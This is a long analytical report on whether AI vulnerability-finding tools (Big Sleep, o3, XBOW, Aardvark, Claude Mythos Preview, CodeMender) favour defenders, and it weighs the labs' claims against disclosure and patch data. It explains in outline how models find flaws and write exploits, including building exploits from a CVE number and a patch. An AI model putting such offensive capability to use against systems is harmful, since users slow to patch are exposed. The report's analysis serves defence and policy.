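# AI labs' claims that their models shift vulnerability discovery toward defenders

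## What do the AI labs claim, and what would make the claim true?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make the software do something its owner does not want. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities to fix them, while criminals and intelligence services look for them to break in. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this searching, and the companies that build them say this can favour defenders over attackers. Google made this argument at length in February 2024, followed by OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2026.

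### One flaw, from mistake to patch

Suppose a volunteer writes a new feature for a free, open-source library that opens image files. She forgets to check a number in the file's header, so a file with a very large number there makes the library write data into the wrong part of memory. This flaw is a vulnerability. The project's maintainer, who looks after it and decides which changes go in, accepts the feature without noticing the flaw. The vulnerability is a zero-day, meaning the software's maker does not yet know about it or has not fixed it. A vendor, a business that supplies software to customers, then builds the library into its photo app, which puts the flaw on millions of phones.

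An attacker who finds the flaw can keep quiet and write an exploit, which is working code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. Here the exploit is a picture that takes over the phone when the victim opens the picture. A researcher might find the same flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding the library large numbers of generated files and watching for crashes. She reports it to the maintainer, who has to triage reports, deciding which are real and how urgent each is. Some will be false positives, reports of vulnerabilities that are not there. This one is real, so the maintainer writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. The flaw also gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with a number such as CVE-2024-9143. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and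 two universities, that by custom the finder gives the maintainer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details.

The phones stay vulnerable until the vendor puts the repaired library into its app and ships an update, and each user installs it. In the meantime, users are arguably more exposed than before, since anyone can read the patch and see which line was wrong. Companies are often slow to install updates. Lbath and colleagues note that it can take more than half a year for 90% of a firm's computers to receive a fix for client software.

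### Google's defender's dilemma

The fullest statement of the labs' claim is Google's policy paper *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024). Venables and Hansen (2024), two Google security executives, launched it in *How AI can strengthen digital security* on 16 February 2024, as the Munich Security Conference opened. The paper addresses the "defender's dilemma", in which defenders have to protect everything all the time, while attackers can choose among many targets and need to succeed only once. Google says this is partly because the engineers who designed the internet's core protocols focused on getting data through and gave little thought to identity or authorisation, and because every later layer of software has added complexity.

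Google then describes three asymmetries. One concerns resources: millions of organisations hold something that an attacker wants, and most of them employ no IT staff at all. Another concerns attention. A large company does have security staff, but its systems grow along with it and its analysts struggle to keep up with alerts, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one target and wait for a mistake. The asymmetry of information is the one that bears most directly on vulnerability discovery. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it secret and exploit it for years. Google adds that over 40% of the zero-days discovered in 2022 were variants of vulnerabilities that people had already reported. (Researchers call the deliberate hunt for such relatives, starting from a known, fixed flaw, variant analysis.)

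AI is supposed to help with all three. Software that analyses alerts at machine speed eases the shortage of attention. Developers who run an AI search for flaws every time they build their product learn of its weaknesses before outsiders do, which Google thinks could "reduce or even flip" the asymmetry of information. On resources, Google argues that a tool that supplies expertise helps defenders more, because every attacker already has some skill while tens of thousands of small organisations have little or none.

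That last step is weaker than it looks, because Google itself expects AI to help attackers "with limited resources and capabilities", which is the same levelling effect for attackers. Easier access to expertise may also lead people to attack who would otherwise never have tried. Moreover, a construction firm with no IT staff does not write the software it runs, so it can install patches but depends on someone else to make them.

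Google offered early evidence in 2024. Its Gemini model had fixed 15% of the bugs found by one family of testing tools. Gemini had also written new fuzz targets, the small pieces of code that pass a fuzzer's inputs to one part of a program, and these raised the share of code tested by up to 30% across more than 120 projects. Both are useful engineering results, but they don't compare defenders with attackers. Google concedes that attackers can also use a system that finds vulnerabilities for defenders, and warns that without careful intervention this could lead to another arms race.

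The requests to regulators follow from the diagnosis. Google wants governments to

- let developers go on training models on publicly available data, and release useful security data of their own;
- refrain from giving users a right to opt out of AI security functions;
- allow AI defences in critical infrastructure and speed up public purchasing of them;
- match requirements for human oversight to the risk;
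- keep the most advanced technology from hostile states.

The paper does not address vendors' legal responsibility for insecure software. It comes closest in a remark that AI defences will be necessary, "and possibly required", for critical systems, and in an appendix entry that favours requiring secure development practices for AI systems. The omission is curious because Google quotes the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) on the excessive burden that end users carry, and Objective 3.3 of that strategy proposes to shift liability onto companies that fail to take reasonable precautions with their software. The paper also links to a blog post in which Google (2023) agreed with US officials that companies should take responsibility for cyberattacks and called for products that are "secure by default", but that post does not propose legal liability either.

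### The claim after 2024

Later in 2024 the team behind Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Google's vulnerability research group Project Zero, announced that the agent had found a flaw in the database engine SQLite before it reached an official release. Writing for Google Project Zero, the team hoped for "an asymmetric advantage for defenders", reasoning that attackers can't use a flaw that developers fix before release. The team also called the results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably do at least as well.

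OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* (2025), which announced an agent that scans code and proposes patches, said the aim was to tip the balance "in favor of defenders". Anthropic made a similar claim on 7 April 2026, when it released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that such capabilities would soon spread to less careful actors and that defenders needed to act first. The company called the project a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders.

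Anthropic's own researchers were more guarded on the same day. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected defenders to gain more "eventually", but they allowed that attackers might gain more at first if labs released models carelessly, and they warned of a tumultuous transition. They cited the history of fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers and which now help to secure much open-source software. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a fuzzer only produces a crash, which a skilled person then has to turn into an exploit. Mythos Preview can also write the exploit, and Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that made it better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

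By 2 June the emphasis had moved from finding vulnerabilities to dealing with them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) ends with the hope of "a permanent advantage for defenders", but it also states that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which sets a rough deadline.

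All three companies sell what they recommend. Google's paper promotes Gemini, VirusTotal and its consultancy Mandiant while asking governments to buy AI security tools faster. OpenAI turned Aardvark into Codex Security in March 2026 and began offering it to business and education customers of ChatGPT. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Anthropic also sells a scanning product, Claude Security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a company whose model beats its rivals has little to lose by creating buzz before a commercial launch. It also predicts that defenders will gain the upper hand in the long term. The companies' commercial motive is a good reason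 to want evidence from people with nothing to sell, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

### Three claims under one phrase

"An advantage for defenders" can mean that AI finds real flaws, that defenders find them before attackers do, or that users end up safer. The labs tend to shift between these different claims in their announcements.

The claim that AI finds real flaws is the easiest to check. Checking it requires confirmation from someone other than the finder, ideally the maintainer, along with the number of reports that turned out to be wrong and an account of how much a human contributed. Lbath and colleagues grade published results in roughly this way, separating a developer's unsupported claims from reports with checkable details and from independent confirmation. The number of wrong reports matters a great deal, because in the public records they examined, the share of reports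 that proved valid ranged from about 5% at one open-source project, curl, in 2025 to 97% at another, wolfSSL. Two of the best-known cases, a Linux flaw that the researcher Sean Heelan found and the company XBOW's rise up the rankings of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, come from outside the labs.

A long list of confirmed flaws is little evidence that defenders found them first, because attackers don't publish what they already have. An older estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite suggests that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. If so, most of the flaws defenders fix are not the ones attackers hold. AI may be raising that rate, since people with similar tools may find similar flaws. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the agreed period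 of secrecy had ended.

Mosk (2026), an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tests the labs' claim indirectly in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by comparing firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. One of his measures is the share of vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure. If that share falls among the firms with access, and the number of attacks does not rise, defenders are plausibly finding some vulnerabilities that attackers would previously have exploited first. Mosk notes that he can see vendors issue fixes, but not whether or when users install them.

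Showing that users end up safer therefore requires separate evidence about installed patches and successful attacks. The fix first has to work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) found that after an AI system's repair had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). The intervals were not independent of one another, so that percentage is not a reliable failure rate. People also have to install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Successful attacks are also hard to count, because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions.

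### What could push the balance either way

The argument that models favor defenders depends on advantages defenders already have. A vendor has its own source code, while an outsider attacking a closed product usually has only the compiled program. A vendor can also search for flaws before release. If the maintainer of the image library had used a good model to find the flaw in the new feature before accepting it, there would have been no zero-day, no CVE and no wait for users to update. The October update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that even an attacker with a working exploit usually has to take several further steps inside a network, each of which gives defenders a chance to detect the attack.

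These advantages have limits. Attackers can read open-source code too, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also reverse-engineer closed-source programs. Early access gives defenders only a temporary lead. Lbath and colleagues find that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, match the scores of closed models on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. Defenders have that long to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed, and installation alone can take six months.

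AI could instead favor attackers, who can use the same tools. Heldt and colleagues tested AI models on attack and repair in five software environments whose flaws were not public. The models scored better at attack in three of them and better at repair in the other two. An attacker also needs only one flaw that works, and slow patching leaves old flaws available to exploit. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview build exploits from only a CVE number and a pointer to the code change that fixed the flaw, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Finding more flaws can even hurt defenders. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's fixes as a queue in which, if flaws arrive faster than staff can deal with them, triage gets worse and the backlog of unfixed flaws leaves the company exposed.

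*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine existing arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, considers how AI would change each, and concludes that no single answer covers them all. Some of the disagreement is about timing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) draws on 2019 work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens as both sides invest more. A simplified version of their reasoning shows how Anthropic's "eventually" could be right, and what that depends on.

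In a simple model with 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. If defenders fix everything they find and every user installs every fix, attackers are left with the flaws that they found and defenders missed, on average 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 9 flaws at p = 0.1, 25 at p = 0.5 and 9 again at p = 0.9, so better tools help attackers until p reaches 0.5 and help defenders after that. If only a share s of users has installed each fix, the average number of flaws that attackers can use against a typical user is 100 × p × (1 − s × p). At s = 0.5, the same three values of p give 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5 flaws, and better search keeps helping attackers all the way to p = 1.

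The toy model ignores that programmers keep adding new flaws, that two copies of the same AI model will not search independently, and that a vendor with early access has a higher p than its attackers. But it does show how much the outcome depends on installing fixes. Better tools begin to favour defenders at p = 1/(2s), which means both sides must be finding half of all flaws if every fix is installed, and about 63% if 80% are installed.

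## What did the AI systems find, and how strong is the evidence?

The best-known AI discoveries of 2024 and 2025 came from models that newer ones, such as Claude Mythos Preview, have since surpassed. Google's Big Sleep agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI built Aardvark on GPT-5. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could reproduce 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). The older results are therefore a poor guide to what AI can find today, but the labs based their early claims on some of them, and maintainers have published their own accounts of several.

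### Big Sleep and SQLite

In 2024, a team in a US government contest for AI security tools found a minor crash in SQLite, which is built into many other programs. The Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find a more serious flaw in SQLite.

Google Project Zero gave the agent a variant-analysis task. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then showed the agent each remaining change, along with the programmer's description, and asked the agent to search the current code for related flaws. They thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because the agent could start from a specific theory based on an earlier bug.

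The agent could read the source code and run SQLite in a debugger. In the successful run, it started from a large change to the way SQLite plans certain queries. Its first idea of what might be wrong was vague, and its first test failed because the researchers' copy of SQLite lacked a required extension. The agent found a substitute, generate_series, which produces a list of numbers. SQLite crashed when the agent requested an entry in that list by row ID.

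SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 as a special code for the row ID. One function in generate_series did not handle this code. It subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a short list, so −1 became −2 and the program wrote to memory before the start of the list. The agent was working on a debug build, where a built-in check stops the program at that point. In the release build that the team tested, the write corrupts a pointer that the program uses a moment later, which an attacker could probably exploit.

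SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in early October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the flaw reached an official release. The fix is good evidence that the flaw was real. There is little evidence of how reliable the agent was, because Project Zero describes one successful run and doesn't say how many runs found nothing or reported flaws that weren't there.

The team also tried to find the bug with AFL, a widely used fuzzer, and failed after 150 CPU-hours. This is limited evidence that AI outperforms fuzzing, because AFL is badly suited to database queries. Most of the inputs it generates are invalid, and SQLite rejects them immediately. SQLite's regular fuzzing had missed the bug because one setup left out the generate_series function and another used an older version of it without the mistake. These problems explain why the team expected a purpose-built fuzzer to do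 at least as well as the AI.

### The attack Google says it stopped

Nobody was exploiting the 2024 flaw. In July 2025 Google made a much bigger claim about a different SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, announced that the company had found a critical vulnerability "known only to threat actors" shortly before they were going to use it. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025) wrote that Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. If this is right, it is rare evidence that defenders fixed a flaw just before attackers would have used it.

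In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat-intelligence staff had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. They passed the traces to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. The agent therefore had a hint, though perhaps a slight one. Google declined to name the attackers or describe the traces. The Hacker News (2025) carried the same explanation from Google, so it adds no independent evidence.

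Google's technical advisory on the flaw is public in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), a post to a security mailing list. For certain queries, SQLite copied a 32-bit number that tracked columns into a signed 16-bit number, which can't go above 32,767. If a query had more columns than that, the number turned negative and SQLite read and wrote memory outside the proper area. Google rated the flaw's severity High and thought an attacker could use it to run code remotely.

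SQLite's developers describe the flaw more modestly, as a read off the end of an array by someone who can already inject SQL into an application. They argue that few real applications let outsiders do that, so most CVEs against SQLite don't affect most users. The developers have some interest in playing flaws down, as Google does in playing them up. Their dates also differ, possibly because of a clerical error. Google's advisory gives 28 June 2025 for the report and 30 June for the fix, while SQLite's developers date the fix to 27 June and the release containing it to 28 June.

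Outsiders can verify that the flaw existed and that SQLite's developers fixed it, but they have to rely on Google's claim that attackers knew about it and were about to use it.

### AI-written fuzz targets and CVE-2024-9143

Google's other main example from 2024 used AI differently. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, can only reach code for which someone has written a fuzz target. Writing these by hand is slow, so Google had a language model write them. An ordinary fuzzer, rather than the model, then finds the crash.

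The model drafts a fuzz target and corrects it until it compiles. It then runs the target briefly to remove obvious mistakes, runs it for longer, and triages any crashes. When Google announced the project in August 2023, the model handled only the drafting and compiling. By late 2024 it handled all of these steps, though people still repaired the vulnerabilities. Google attributes much of the improvement to giving the model more information about each project, such as its function definitions and existing tests, which left less for the model to make up.

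AI-written fuzz targets reached more than 370,000 lines of code in 272 projects that OSS-Fuzz had not previously covered. In one project, the number of covered lines rose from 77 to 5,434. Fuzzing with these targets uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities. That is few compared with the at least 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had reported in its eight years, but these projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the new vulnerabilities was in a function of the cJSON library that already had a human-written target. A fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss a bug that appears only under particular settings.

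Google highlighted one flaw, CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix on 16 October. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

OpenSSL is a "critical" library, as Google said, but OpenSSL (2024) rated the severity of this flaw Low. The flaw is in functions that accept a description of an elliptic curve, a mathematical object used in encryption. An invalid description can make them read or write outside the proper area of memory, and OpenSSL could not easily rule out that an attacker might take over a machine this way. But all the relevant protocols its developers knew of either use a fixed set of curves or describe curves in a format that can't represent the harmful values. OpenSSL thought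 it unlikely that any vulnerable application existed, and it didn't issue a new release for the fix. A person, Viktor Dukhovni, wrote the fix.

CVE-2024-9143 is well-confirmed evidence that AI can extend fuzzing to code people had neglected, though it does little to show that the vulnerability put anyone in danger.

### Heelan's hundred runs

Sean Heelan, a security researcher outside the labs, published how often o3 failed, which Google didn't do for its own systems. In 2025 he was examining ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had found a use-after-free flaw there by hand. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, so an attacker may be able to put something else there in the meantime. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan tested whether o3 could find the same flaw.

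Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, which covered one ksmbd command and the functions it calls, down to the depth needed to include the flaw. He explained what ksmbd does, told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, and asked it to report no bugs rather than false ones. o3 had no tools, so it could only read the code. Heelan had already narrowed the search by choosing the code and the type of flaw, although a program could follow the rule he used to choose the code.

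Heelan ran this test 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that the code had no bug. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. He doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to matter much. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

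Heelan then gave o3 the code for all the commands, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the original flaw only once. But in the other reports he found a real vulnerability he hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. Two connections to ksmbd can share one session, and if one of them logs off, ksmbd discards the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. Heelan estimated that there was about one true report for every 50 false ones.

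Heelan also learned from the report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, because for a short time a second connection could still use the discarded record. Some of o3's earlier reports had identified this problem, while others contained the same mistake as his fix.

A success rate of 8% or 1% sounds poor, but a computer can simply try again. If each run has probability p of finding a flaw, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

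1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each run has an 8% chance of a hit, nine runs give a 53% chance of at least one. If the chance is 1%, it takes 69 runs to reach even odds. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes 36 runs at the 8% rate and 299 at the 1% rate. The 1% estimate is very rough because one hit in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 0.025% and 5.4%. Across that range, reaching even odds could take from 13 to more than 2,700 runs.

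The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that p is not zero. More runs would not have helped Sonnet 3.5 if it was unable to detect the flaw. The formula also assumes that someone recognises the true report. In the smaller test, Heelan had about three and a half false reports for each true one, which is manageable, but at 50 to 1 he doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough. Running the model more often produces more reports of both kinds. An attacker could have rented the same model and run it just as many times, but would also have had to sort through the false reports.

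### XBOW on HackerOne

Sorting true reports from false ones is easier if a machine can test them. XBOW, a start-up that sells automated security testing, built its system around this idea and tried it on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward called a bounty. In June 2025, XBOW announced that it had reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking.

XBOW tested systems from outside, as an attacker would, without source code or inside knowledge. Its success is therefore evidence of what AI can do for attackers as well as defenders, and it did not depend on the advantage a vendor gets from having its own code.

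People did a fair amount of the work around XBOW's system, which the company says needs "no human input". Staff helped to interpret the rules of each bounty programme and built a scoring system to pick promising targets. The AI then looked for flaws, and separate programs called validators checked what it found. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in a browser and checked whether the code ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt warning people "not to trust language models" when the models report a vulnerability. XBOW's security team reviewed the reports before sending them, as HackerOne requires for automated tools.

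XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports. This section lists each outcome with the points it earns under the scoring rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*.

| Outcome | XBOW's reports | Points per report |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | +7 |
| Triaged | 303 | +7, lost if the company later rejects the report |
| Duplicate | 208 | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the earlier report |
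| Informative | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if the sender withdrew it |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | None yet |

XBOW also wrote that the programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue, but its own figures contradict this. Companies had accepted 433 reports, or about 41%, and had not yet decided on 158. They had marked others "informative", meaning useful but not requiring action. XBOW says that many of these came from programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw, so some may have described real flaws. Most duplicates presumably did too, but the companies already knew about those. If all the duplicates count as real, about 72% of the decided reports described real flaws, which would be a respectable record for an automated tool.

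The US ranking is also a narrow measure. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, country rankings count the reputation points people gain over a chosen period, and include only those who opted in by selecting their country. Bounties bring extra points, from 10 for a small one to 50 for one far above the programme's average, so six small bounties earn more of these points than one very large one. This favours a system that can test thousands of websites at once.

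Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, said that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He told CyberScoop, in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, that XBOW's findings were mainly of low to medium severity. XBOW's own figures are slightly more favorable. Companies rated a third of its reports critical or high (54 and 242, respectively), out of the 885 from the previous 90 days for which it gives a severity. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. He also said that the bounties did not cover the cost of running the system.

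HackerOne soon began ranking individuals separately from companies and other groups. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* explains that bots did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting, which are also easy for a validator to check. XBOW went on to top the global ranking for the second quarter of 2025 and then lost interest in the contest. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, wrote that testing software before anyone outside can reach it brings the greatest benefit, and that XBOW would now concentrate on doing this for customers.

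### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI designed Aardvark for this kind of early testing, with full access to the owner's code. The agent reads the whole codebase and writes a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect and from whom. It then checks each new change against that model. When a customer first connects a project, it also checks the project's history. If it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy of the software. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then drafts a patch, and a person reviews it before accepting it.

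When OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025, it reported that the agent had found 92% of the flaws in test codebases. Some of the flaws were already known, and OpenAI had planted the others. OpenAI did not say how many codebases or flaws there were, and planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. It also reported that Aardvark's discoveries in open-source projects had received ten CVEs, which is firmer evidence but a small sample.

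OpenAI published no false-positive rate, so the 92% is hard to interpret. An agent that finds 46 of the 50 flaws in a codebase scores 92% whether it also raises 4 false alarms or 460. Its reports are very useful in the first case, but in the second a developer has to read eleven reports, on average, to find one real flaw.

When OpenAI relaunched Aardvark as Codex Security in March 2026, it said that false positives had fallen by more than 50% during the trial, again without giving the starting level. The rate could have fallen from 80% to 35% or from 10% to 4%. Over 30 days, the tool had scanned 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws. Critical findings appeared in under 0.1% of changes, which OpenAI took as a sign that the tool produced little noise, but a tool that raises few alarms can still be wrong about most of them. The number of CVEs had reached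 fourteen, including two for flaws that someone else had also reported.

By 22 June 2026 the totals were much larger. Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million changes in over 30,000 codebases, and OpenAI counted more than 70,000 findings that human reviewers had marked as fixed. It also reported over 500,000 findings that software had marked as fixed, but did not explain how this was done. The 70,000 are the better evidence because a person at least looked at each one. A finding can disappear because a programmer rewrote or deleted the code for an unrelated reason, in which case it may never have been a vulnerability.

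## Have more discoveries made software safer?

A company that scans its own code can fix what it finds, but an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source software depends on a maintainer to act on the report. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has given partners access to Claude Mythos Preview and scanned open-source projects itself. The project is the best case for seeing where fixes are held up, because Anthropic publishes counts for most of the steps between finding a flaw and patching it.

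### From finding to patch

Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme, describes a steep drop in numbers at each step from discovery to patching. By 22 May 2026, scans of over 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 findings. Reviewers had confirmed 1,587 critical- or high-severity flaws, and Anthropic had disclosed about 530 to maintainers, who had patched 75.

These numbers match Anthropic's update, but one of the descriptions is slightly inaccurate. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the findings high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found 1,587 to be real, but they agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. The drop from 23,019 to 1,587 is therefore mostly due to how few findings had been checked. The 530 disclosed flaws include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, so they are not all among the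 1,587.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably excludes flaws not yet patched.

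Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May counts for flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

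The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled. Over these 164 days, the total number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3.

The 90-day period no longer explains much of this. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports, all of which were more than five months old by November. The share of real flaws patched may be somewhat higher, since Anthropic has found that many of its reports were duplicates, and some of the unchecked ones were presumably wrong.

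Maintainers also do more of the checking than Anthropic's headline accuracy figure suggests. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an example from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October. Of 34 published reports on curl, the project's maintainers had judged 19 not to describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet decided on nine.

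VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls Glasswing's results a "staggering failure" and counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard shows more fixes (629), probably because most ledger entries stay largely hidden until their disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also treats over 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the duplicate label means that Claude had found the same flaw more than once.

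Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger helps a little, because Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets anyone check later that the details match the fingerprint.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that none of these counts include the fixes Glasswing's partners made to their own products. By May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Companies using Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to the companies fixing their own code. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the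 partners' flaws remain unfixed, but finders who control the code clearly fix flaws faster.

Other organisations are now providing people to fix flaws in open-source projects. The security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, sends maintainers patches as well as reports. Maintainers had accepted 37 of these patches by 22 June, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October, according to Poireault's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Both efforts are useful, but together they amount to about a tenth of the flaws waiting on Anthropic's list alone.

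### How much better is Mythos Preview?

The surge in discoveries does not necessarily mean that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, high- and critical-severity CVEs were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also came with large usage credits, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more.

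curl is a useful test because its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in discovery are fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. These could help defenders a lot, because there are more reports than people have time to review. Exploit writing also helps defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but attackers need an exploit too once they have found a flaw.

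### CodeMender

If maintainers can't write patches fast enough, AI could write them too. Google DeepMind built an agent called CodeMender for this purpose (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*).

CodeMender first uses a debugger and a tool for browsing the source code to look for the cause of a flaw. In one case, the crash report showed a write outside the proper area of memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements.

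CodeMender then drafts a patch and tests it. It can fuzz the new version, compare its behaviour with the old version's, and use a solver to reason about logical conditions in the code. A second language model checks the changes for anything that might break existing functions. If a check fails, CodeMender revises the patch. In October 2025, a person still reviewed every patch before Google submitted it.

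Over six months, open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender, some in projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. Popa and Flynn don't say how many fixes Google submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

CodeMender can also protect against flaws that nobody has found. Google used it on parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, to add annotations that specify how much memory each pointer may access. The compiler uses them to insert checks that stop the program if it exceeds those limits. In 2023, attackers used a libwebp flaw to break into iPhones without the victim tapping anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated code. Adding annotations is a better use of a maintainer's time than fixing such flaws one by one, though it doesn't protect against other kinds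 of mistake or help apps that still contain the old library.

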